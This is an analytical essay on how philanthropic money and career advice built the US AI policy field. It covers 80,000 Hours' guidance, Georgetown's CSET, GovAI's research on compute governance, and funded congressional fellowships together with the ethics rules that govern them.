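No evidence since 2019 has weakened this objection, but it matters more for the individual than for the funder. A donor who supports 200 people can be content if 20 succeed, but each of those people has only one career. The charity advised people against this path if the likelihood of failure would demotivate them.

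A related doubt got less space in the article but may be more serious. The charity did not know how far concern for AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. A recruit's counterfactual influence depends on that difference, and is small if an able, well-briefed official would otherwise have taken the job. The argument is strongest where the job would otherwise stay empty or go to somebody who knows nothing about AI, so it depends heavily on the skills shortage being real.

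Another objection is that a person may not be in the right office at the right time. The 2023 version names more than 20 executive offices and 16 congressional committees that might matter. The charity suggested becoming someone whose advice officials seek, whichever office makes the decision. The October 2022 chip controls bore out the objection, at least on timing. The Commerce Department issued them, and the officials who shaped them had to be in place by then. A reader who took the advice and started a three-year law degree in autumn 2019 would have graduated a few months before the controls were issued.

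The objection about party still holds, but 80,000 Hours' answer to it has weakened. Serving one administration as a political appointee can shut a person out of the next, so the charity suggested staying a nonpartisan civil servant until a top appointment came up. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* reports that the number of career officials in the Senior Executive Service (SES) fell from 8,127 at the end of the Biden administration to 5,837 in January 2026, the lowest since at least 1998. Political appointees held 11.7% of the filled SES posts, a share that had not previously passed 10% in that period. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, will probably remove civil service protections from tens of thousands more employees who influence policy.

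Cutting the 6% estimate by the same 28% would be too simple, because other federal staff also left in large numbers, leaving fewer rivals for promotion, and a later president could fill the empty posts quickly. But an adviser in 2019 could treat the career service as a stable route to promotion, which is much harder to do now.

The last major objection was that a policy job at a leading AI company might be better than an equally senior one in Washington. In 2023, 80,000 Hours generally recommended the company job. The companies mattered more to AI development in the short run and had fewer senior staff, so each job offered more influence. People would also learn more about AI there and could probably move into government fairly easily later.

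The first half of this advice still looks sound, because private companies build the most advanced systems. 80,000 Hours offered little evidence for the second half, and a regulator who used to work for one of the regulated companies may struggle to convince people they are independent. The charity now seems less enthusiastic about the idea. Its later review, *AI policy in the US government*, presents a job at an AI company as one of several ways to show expertise, alongside technical degrees, research, courses and fellowships.

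### What changed in 2025

In April 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours narrowed its work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. It explained in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that companies might plausibly build AGI within a decade. That November it published a guide to US AI policy jobs, which is the source of the PATRIOT Act and COVID-19 examples of policy windows.

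The 2023 article treated the difficulty of being in the right place at the right time as a drawback of the career. The 2025 guide cites it as a reason to prepare early for policy windows and stay flexible about where to work. Its case for career capital is almost the same. 80,000 Hours tells beginners not to insist on AI jobs, because someone who answers phones in a congressional office may gain more useful knowledge and contacts than someone in a narrower AI role.

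In 2023 the charity's recommended routes into government included a law degree from Yale or Harvard. Two years later, it suggested faster routes for readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. It said they should probably prefer a short or part-time master's to a law degree or a PhD. It also suggested fellowships such as Horizon, and junior jobs in Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The charity still thinks some investment in career capital is worth it unless a person is confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027. It adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

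The guide also adds state governments, especially California's, to the places it recommends working, because they move faster than Congress and have fewer technical staff, so one capable person can make a large difference. It adds advocacy organisations too, listed alongside think tanks, and notes that they do more lobbying, so a reader in 2025 could follow the charity's advice and take a job lobbying for a particular bill.

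The guide has no separate advice on working under a hostile administration. It warns that White House staff must advance the president's policies even when they disagree with them, and a footnote adds that, according to some analysts, recent Trump policies have introduced political vetting into hiring for career posts. Even donating to a candidate may rule out some jobs. In its later review, 80,000 Hours says that many people move to outside contractors such as RAND, a research organisation that works for federal agencies, while their party is out of power. Jobs with the minority party in Congress can still build career capital.

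All of this amounts to waiting somewhere useful, which is sensible in a 40-year career. It is a poor fit for someone who expects the decisions to come within three to five years, because a presidential term lasts four. If that person can't work for the current administration, they have better reason to join a state government or an advocacy group than to wait.

The same review gives more weight to carrying out policies, which the charity thinks is often harder than having good ideas. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl spread. AI could change just as quickly after a law passes, and the outcome would then depend on the staff who interpret and update the rules. But the charity rates these jobs as more likely to do accidental harm than most others in AI governance,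 since a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report.

### Where did the advised people go?

80,000 Hours keeps records of "plan changes", cases where someone moved to a higher-impact career at least partly because of its help. It used to rate each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much good it expected its help to do. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) counted 133 changes rated 10 and 20 rated 100 over its whole history. It hoped to help build, within about five years, a network of over 100 people working on AI policy.

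An entry-level policy job typically earned a 10, according to an appendix to that review by 80,000 Hours (2019). A 10 often meant that the person had about a 10% chance of later reaching something worth 100, so the score measured promise more than results. The review and its appendix describe seven people in detail, none of whom was working for the US government. The closest to that was a policy adviser from New Zealand who had enrolled in a security studies degree at Georgetown and estimated a less than 50% chance of being there without the charity's help. Because these cases predate Bowerman's article, they show the charity's starting point but can't be used to judge the article's effect.

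The charity used an invented example to explain why dividing up the credit is also hard. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping Sally change careers and another spends one hour, and she would not have changed without both. Each group can claim the whole benefit as its counterfactual influence. If either group's help would have been enough alone, neither can claim any of it.

Later figures are larger but no more specific about government. 80,000 Hours (2020) reported a net gain of 11 "top plan changes" and 188 lesser ones, but its summary did not divide these by type of employer. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported about 1,400 advice calls a year and said 142 people found positions through its job board in 2024. The review also breaks down job-board placements by organisation, but people can find a vacancy there without following the policy advice, and an employer's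 name doesn't show how senior anyone became. Asked in a fundraising discussion for more evidence of its impact, 80,000 Hours replied that much of its data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses that it could not share.

No one appears to have published a count of how many people entered the federal government because of this advice, or how many of them reached a senior post. The charity doesn't publish names for privacy reasons, but it could publish totals. Good records could show whether anything like 200 people had started such careers, but they could not yet settle whether the 10% figure was right, because someone who started in 2019 would be only about seven years into a career.

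## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was Open Philanthropy's largest for AI, and it created dozens of jobs in Washington. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy attributed the grant's size partly to the long commitment that a new centre needs. It also called the grant the best chance it expected for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of, the lack of good long-run advice to policymakers about AI.

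The title of Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* shows how much this money could buy in such a small field. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that when people heard the plan for a whole organisation on the subject, they asked whether that meant four people.

### Why Jason Matheny

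The idea for CSET came from Jason Matheny, its first director. Matheny had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he explained that as an official he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against. He usually had less analysis than he wanted, because time was short or technologists and analysts worked separately. He wanted CSET to provide that analysis to his former colleagues.

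Open Philanthropy privately asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about Matheny and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for a given cost, since he had worked for many years in global health. It thought he combined these qualities "to a unique degree". Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, had spent years trying to persuade people that competition with China mattered. He believes CSET exists only because of Matheny. In Schneider's view, the funders needed someone they already trusted to tell them that China's progress in AI was a security problem.

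The rest of the founding team supplied skills that a university department would have struggled to assemble:

- William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its unit for open sources, and had taught Chinese at Georgetown.
- Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.
- Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon.
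- Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.
- Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing studying China's AI industry.

Other staff came from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. The former officials knew what an agency could use and whom to call there, and the linguists and data scientists gave them something new to offer. Matheny also chose offices near the Capitol so that staff could easily meet with lawmakers.

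### Superiority and security

Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, held the same view, and Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette* (2018), his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted that the American armed forces have strong reasons to want better technology than any adversary, but he argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security".

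Deterrence, the usual argument for superiority, works against deliberate attacks but not accidents. Danzig expected complex new systems to produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which arise from a system as a whole rather than from any single part. He saw the First World War, for example, as an emergent effect of how countries had adapted to new technology. Inventions also spread quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on them. Each step that keeps the United States ahead therefore tends to raise the chance that somebody loses control of a dangerous technology. Danzig thought nobody could estimate this risk reliably, and that keeping humans "in the loop" would help little, and less over time.

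He recommended that the armed forces shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wanted them to design systems that can recover from failure, because fixing a technology after everyone depends on it is extremely expensive and may be impossible. His most difficult recommendation was for the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. Open Philanthropy applied the argument to advanced AI, where it feared arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons if they waited.

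CSET has followed Danzig only in part. One of Matheny's three original lines of research was how competing nations could avoid technological accidents and miscalculation, and he said in 2019 that people should worry more about how easily AI systems broke than about how powerful they were. CSET staff later wrote about classifying the harms AI causes and about people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. But much of its work compares American and Chinese capabilities, and it called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

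This was probably hard to avoid. CSET takes some of its research questions from officials, and Danzig complained that those officials think mostly about superiority. CSET's analysts would lose their audience if they ignored the questions, but answering them may help speed up the competition that Danzig and Open Philanthropy feared.

### Translations, data and briefings

Much of CSET's research starts from documents that are available but hard to use. Its translators work mainly from Chinese. By the end of 2023 they had translated 510 documents, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan, and published 192 of them, according to CSET (2023). Each published translation comes with a synopsis and notes on the source and its terminology. People outside CSET can also request translations.

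The data team works with collections too large for anyone to read. One of its harder tasks is working out which names refer to the same organisation. In Toner's example, "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google, so an analyst who treats them as separate will undercount the company's work. The team also builds free public tools. One shows where China has made progress in chip manufacturing and where the United States still leads, and another collects AI laws and standards from around the world.

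Analysts turn this material into reports and shorter papers. CSET's *Funding Policy* describes a research agenda that comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from the staff's own ideas. In August 2021, CSET quoted Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, as saying that the funding model let researchers pursue the most important topics because they were not tied to short-term deliverables. A think tank that depends on small contracts has less freedom to choose its topics.

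CSET staff then present the results to officials. CSET counted more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but more than 300 of these were media interviews and quotations. The rest were more than 300 briefings and eight appearances as witnesses at hearings and similar proceedings.

CSET's policy is not to lobby or advocate for policies, although its authors may say which actions would improve security. Toner told ChinaTalk that staff had always done more than publish. They seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. This can mean helping with a policy that somebody else is already considering. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment in foreign technology, for instance, CSET asked officials how they would apply the controls and whether they had the information to do it.

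CSET's staff sometimes advocate for policies as well. In 2025 three CSET researchers wrote in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI. This was lobbying in the ordinary sense, though probably not under tax law. CSET reprinted the passage in its annual report.

### From a question to the White House

CSET's work on language models shows how long the process can take. Its researchers studied whether the models could produce disinformation automatically and published a first report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021. That October they held a workshop with colleagues from OpenAI and Stanford to explore the implications. They then wrote a second report on how people might misuse the models and how to reduce the risk, and briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on it on 16 March 2023.

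The briefing came 22 months after the first report and three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A team that started work when ChatGPT came out could hardly have held the workshop and finished the second report by then. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this advantage for people who prepare early, and CSET says the 2021 work gave policymakers an 18-month head start. But CSET names no decision that the briefing changed, and if officials first paid attention to the research in 2023, the head start mostly helped the researchers rather than policymakers.

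A report can influence policy sooner if officials are already debating its subject. In February 2023, two CSET researchers, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong, identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for more detailed data on these investments. The administration was then deciding whether to restrict them. According to CSET, the resulting executive order reflected some of the report's recommendations. This is consistent with Toner's account of close contact with officials, but it doesn't show whether officials took the ideas from CSET or would have arrived at them anyway.

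### More money, more staff

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. That August it added $38.92 million over three years, intended particularly for work on security and AI. With the original $55 million, the three grants total $101.9 million. When CSET announced the August funding, it put the increase at $42 million and the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Neither organisation explains the difference of about $3 million between the two August figures.

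CSET started in 2019 with two people. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. At the end of 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and had produced more than 250 reports. In 2024 it published over 80 pieces of analysis and held hundreds of briefings, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

These figures show that the grant built a large and productive institution, which was its first purpose. They say little about whether policy improved.

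### What became of the funder's doubts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy published reasons the grant might fail. One was that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were still poorly understood.

This fear turned out to be wrong for much of CSET's work. By August 2021, the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had all cited its research, though the commission's use of it is weaker evidence because Matheny was a member. Officials had practical questions about Chinese technology, computer chips and the AI workforce, and CSET could answer them with existing data.

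Advice about advanced AI came more slowly. CSET studied the growth of computing power in AI and held a workshop with Google DeepMind in July 2023 on the risks of the most capable systems. But Toner, who comes from the AI safety community, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that most of her colleagues did not share that community's focus on artificial general intelligence. She was then hiring someone to work on frontier AI. She said she was expanding this work because the gap between existing systems and hypothetical future ones had shrunk over the previous two years, so researchers could now study the subject with evidence. The funder's doubt in 2019 was therefore reasonable for this part of CSET's remit.

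Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might prompt regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI, although it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Congress passed no broad law regulating AI during the five years of the original grant. CSET's clearest connection to a major restriction was its papers on chips, which contributed to the thinking behind US export controls. People disagree about whether those controls were premature or harmful. By 2025, as the article in The Hill shows, some CSET researchers were more worried that Congress would prevent regulation than that it would regulate too early.

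The third doubt concerned Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, about two years into the five-year grant, and later became head of RAND. Open Philanthropy still made the $38.92 million grant after his departure. The new grant was meant to supplement the original and came to about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the original. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new money validated CSET's work.

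Murdick had an obvious interest in seeing it that way, but a funder that had lost confidence probably wouldn't have spent so much. Open Philanthropy's short public note on the August grant doesn't discuss the change of director, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the funder. Schneider may be right that CSET wouldn't have existed without Matheny, but it was evidently able to continue after he left. His departure was also a success by the funder's standards, since one of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs.

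### CSET in 2025 and 2026

Toner succeeded Murdick on 2 September 2025, becoming interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director. It also listed 48 other people, not counting non-resident fellows and affiliates. That suggests a smaller staff than the 63 of 2023, though the two counts may have used different rules.

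The funding has changed more. The 2021 grants were supposed to last through 2025, and Murdick wrote in his letter for the 2023 annual report that CSET would diversify its funding. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) doesn't list Open Philanthropy among the year's donors. Its support may not have ended, because the list covers gifts made that year and could omit money from an earlier grant. The largest donors were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, at $1 million or more each. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation were among those giving between $100,000 and $999,999. The minimums for all donors add up to only about $2.4 million, although the top category has no upper limit.

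Some of the new supporters have a commercial interest in what CSET studies. Apple gave at least $15,000. Nvidia, whose chip exports depend on rules that CSET analyses, gave less, as did Danzig. CSET's advisory board includes Joel Meyer, who heads work with civilian federal agencies at the AI company Anthropic, and Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce. CSET requires employees to disclose outside interests and may remove them from projects where there is a conflict. A gift of a few thousand dollars from Nvidia is unlikely to change a report, but CSET would have more to lose by offending a company that gave a million.

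China remains central to CSET's research. For a September 2025 report, its analysts used language models to help examine nearly 3,000 contract awards and see which companies were supplying AI to the Chinese military. They found commercial firms working alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal covered the report as an exclusive, and the next month John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, spoke at a conference that drew on it. CSET says the report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In 2026, CSET began publishing a second series of papers from the same records, on what the military wanted to buy.

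Some of CSET's other work is closer to the concerns that first led Open Philanthropy to AI. In July 2025 CSET held a private workshop on using AI to automate AI research, which some experts think could make progress much faster. The participants disagreed strongly, but CSET found some unexpected agreement and identified data that would help settle the remaining disagreements. Toner considers the subject central for AI insiders but largely absent from policy discussions, as was roughly true of AI and security as a whole when CSET began.

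CSET also has more competition than it used to. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND now has a very large programme on emerging technology, and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, does more translations and data visualisation. She took this as a sign that CSET's model works, and inspiring imitators was one of the founders' aims. Her account does not establish how much of the growth was due to CSET's example rather than the general rise of interest in AI.

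### Who went into government

In August 2021, CSET reported that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Congress and other parts of the government. Some current staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. CSET didn't say how many people this included, and it doesn't seem to have published a total since. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked as research assistants by August 2021, but there is no published figure for how many of them took government jobs.

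CSET's website has a page for alumni, so an outsider could start counting those who took government jobs. It would be harder to tell how many of them owed those jobs to CSET. Matheny, Murdick, Hannas and Sulmeyer had all held senior or specialist government posts before CSET existed, and people with careers like theirs could probably have returned to government without it. CSET's effect is likely to be larger for a junior analyst who arrived with a degree and left with several published reports and contacts in Congress.

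## GovAI and the academic research centres

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started with questions that hardly any official had thought of, whereas CSET was built to answer questions officials were already asking. Allan Dafoe set up a research group at Yale in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. The group moved to Oxford and in 2018 became a centre within the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others studied threats to humanity's long-run future.

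GovAI was small, with five full-time researchers (GovAI 2018). In an interview from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe put the number of people working on governance at almost a dozen. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. CSET had received more than 30 times as much by then. The comparison is a little unfair to GovAI, because Open Philanthropy had also given £13.3 million to the institute that housed it.

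In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's standing as a university centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI left Oxford to become an independent non-profit, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group since its time at Yale, took over as director. The Future of Humanity Institute stayed at Oxford and closed in April 2024.

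### What a university centre does differently

In his August 2018 research agenda, Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading AI company concluding, a year later, that with a big push it could build systems with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within six to 24 months. He asked what the company and governments should do. Dafoe defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

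Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters: what AI might be able to do and how soon, how companies, governments and the public would behave, and what institutions people would ideally create. The agenda consists largely of questions, and he deliberately gave no strong advice about which to tackle first. He was writing for scholars, policymakers and donors who prioritized extreme risks. Among others, he thanked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Danzig and Toner for their help, as well as Carrick Flynn, who later ran for Congress, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

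CSET's report on American investors in Chinese AI dealt with a decision that officials were about to make. GovAI's researchers were asking whether rivalry would lead countries to neglect safety, a question they could spend years on because no official needed an immediate answer. They reached governments mostly through publications, invitations and the later careers of their colleagues. More than 50 news outlets covered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which GovAI and its parent institute largely prepared. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI strategy led to an invitation to lecture to Washington policymakers at Georgetown.

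When researchers start early on big questions, their answers may never become proposals. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that most of the field's work has tried to clarify the problem, and that there has been less organised work on drafting concrete policies. It also notes that a significant portion of the important work is unpublished. weeatquince made a similar complaint in 2021.

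Cambridge has two comparable centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Both stayed part of the university, and their researchers worked with GovAI researchers on the subject where academic work came closest to government policy.

### Why chips are easier to govern

Tim Hwang was among the first to point out, in 2018, the importance of computing power, or "compute", for governing AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the fullest account. Its 19 authors included researchers at GovAI, Cambridge and OpenAI. The paper compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found that it had four advantages for a regulator.

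Compute is easy to detect, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4. Chips are also easy to count, and engineers can measure how fast they run. Compute is easy to withhold too, because two people can't use the same computing power at once and whoever has the chips can cut a user off. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

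Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A government that can influence one of these companies can affect the supply of chips to everyone else.

Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

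| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to quantify | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column shows why they wanted to regulate development as well as use. Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, and thieves can run a stolen copy where no regulator will find it. The best chance to intervene is therefore during training, while the developer still needs a huge number of chips in one place.

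Governments could use compute to see who is building what, to change who gets to build it, or to enforce rules. Possible measures ranged from an international register of chips to hardware that would let a risky training run start only if several parties agreed. The researchers differed widely over which of these measures would be desirable, if any. They warned that the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips. It therefore remained uncertain whether governing compute in these ways would do more good than harm.

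### Did governments use the research?

Some of these researchers had taken the idea to the British government the year before. In Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (GovAI, 2023), five people from GovAI, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised a government review for doing too little to ensure that people used compute responsibly. They suggested that companies should have to report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps one day obtain a licence for them.

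*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed registration and reporting requirements for "frontier AI", its term for highly capable general models that could endanger public safety. It suggested that regulators could start with models trained with very large amounts of compute. It acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough to use in a regulation.

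Both the American executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act use compute thresholds. The EU's is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. Executive orders and EU laws don't list their sources, so the resemblance only suggests influence. OpenAI staff helped write all three documents, and officials could just as easily have heard the idea from the companies. The British government did adopt the vocabulary, and titled its discussion paper for the November 2023 summit *Frontier AI*.

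Influence is easier to trace through people. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, previously worked in the UK Cabinet Office. He later served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Other GovAI staff advised the European Commission's research centre on which models the Act should cover, according to GovAI (2026). This roughly fits Dafoe's theory of impact, since he expected most of the value to come from people.

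The timing makes the academics look less influential. The fullest paper on compute governance came out in February 2024, 16 months after the United States restricted chip exports to China and four months after the executive order. It cites the export restrictions as evidence that compute can be governed, so by then the research was partly explaining what governments had already done.

The thresholds have also become outdated quickly. Training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that at first covers only the largest model will by then cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the new leader's compute. The rules also rely on companies' own reports, with no independent technical check, and verifying how chips were used has proved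 much harder than counting them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and uses compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. The early rules focused on pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Later training by trial and error now matters more, as does the computing power a model uses while answering. Anderljung and colleagues had expected something like this and wanted regulators to refine the definition over time.

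### The fellows

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then research a topic of their choice with a supervisor. The result may be anything from a journal article to an opinion piece.

Applications to the programme rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81 in one part and 74 in another, but on either count GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. The higher figure was a 125% increase, which implies 36 fellows in 2024. GovAI also had 15 research scholars, who stay for a year, and lent some staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

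About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. It is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed to these results, because the programme rejects more than 99% of its applicants and the people it chooses would probably have done well anyway. A fairer test of its effect would compare the fellows with the applicants who only just missed a place.

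Alumni who finished in 2025 went to the UK's AI Security Institute, to think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, and to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to GovAI, alumni have also worked in the US Senate, the Commerce Department and the EU's AI Office, and at RAND and CSET. A recruitment notice for GovAI's US policy course also lists the National Security Council and the White House science office, but that list includes affiliates and staff as well as alumni.

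None of these lists gives the number of people at each place. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni went on to do, so it could presumably publish totals without naming anyone.

### Training people for the companies

Those totals would help settle the objection that the academic centres trained people for AI companies as much as for governments. Dafoe, who moved to DeepMind, is the most prominent example. He later told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally advising two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could do more from inside, where he would understand the decisions they faced and could advise many more people. He had concluded from history that a great deal depends on who is present at critical moments and what ideas they bring. He also wanted to help leaders who had good judgement and took safety seriously, as he thought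 Hassabis and Legg did.

The case for advising from inside fits his theory of impact, which covered chief executives as well as officials. His praise of Hassabis and Legg is harder for outsiders to assess because they were his employers.

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The eight included Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who had both been at GovAI before working at OpenAI. Company employees know things about training models that academics don't, but these employees were helping to design rules for their own employers, and a licensing system can protect established companies from new competitors.

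GovAI's formal reply was a conflict-of-interest policy from the time when Dafoe worked at DeepMind and chaired GovAI's advisory board. Under the policy, GovAI asks people to stay out of decisions where they have a moderate or strong conflict. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations, and most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy. Dafoe is no longer on the board, whose five members include Toner and Ding.

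These rules cover decisions and donations, but they can't do much about a young researcher who hopes to work at DeepMind and so writes a gentler paper about it.

A better reply is that some alumni who join companies later move into government. Leung left OpenAI for the UK's AI Security Institute, where she is chief technology officer, and she also advises the prime minister on AI. If many alumni follow that route, time at a company is partly training for government, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023, but one career can't show how common the route is. GovAI has also never promised to serve only governments. Its stated mission includes decision-makers in industry, and its researchers advise AI companies on their safety policies. That answers the charge that GovAI has failed at its own aims, but a donor who mainly wanted better-informed governments still has reason to ask how many alumni go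 on to work in government.

### The move to Washington

GovAI now calls itself a think tank. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and has since opened an office there. In 2026 it advertised for someone to lead its work on federal policy. In the advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, GovAI said it had six researchers working on federal policy and might eventually have dozens of staff in Washington. They would produce public reports as well as private analysis at policymakers' request, and act as "honest brokers" instead of arguing for conclusions chosen in advance. GovAI also planned a course for congressional and executive branch staff in autumn 2026.

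GovAI can afford to expand. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, which puts it close to CSET's size.

Its research questions have changed too. GovAI's recent American work covers how the Labor Department could measure AI's effects on jobs and how the government might promote exports of American AI. In December 2025 Amelia Michael, a GovAI researcher, compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates. She found similar totals, which suggests that American companies are going to the Gulf for other reasons, such as subsidies or fear of delays at home. An official could use that finding straight away, and the study is much closer to CSET's kind of research than to the 2018 agenda.

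## Fellowships that placed staff in Congress and federal agencies

GovAI's fellows spend three months on research and then look for a job. Other fellowships place people in a senator's office, a congressional committee, a federal agency or a think tank for a year or two, while a non-profit pays their salary. The host gets a specialist at little or no cost, and the fellow gets career capital that is hard to build outside Washington. This arrangement suited a funder that did not know which policies to support, because the host decides what the fellow works on. It also put donor-paid staff in the offices that write laws.

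Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the training and placement of fellows who started in 2023. Those heading for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, mostly online, so they could keep their jobs. Those heading for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks. Programme staff then helped fellows list possible hosts, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. Anyone who found no host in time had to leave the programme.

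Most fellows received $105,000 a year, and recent graduates at think tanks received $70,000, plus help with health care costs. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying much more would attract people who would not work for a government salary afterwards.

### The rules on outside pay

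Members of the House may not accept private money or donated labour for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. Offices should not give fellows any duties that would benefit their sponsor, even indirectly. In one example, a committee may take on a scientist paid by a drug company, as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

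The Senate also requires fellowships to be mainly educational. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets this requirement, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), and also gains a free member of staff. Senate offices must report who pays each fellow. But in 2021 fellows had to disclose their own finances only if they earned at least $132,552, well above Open Philanthropy's standard stipend.

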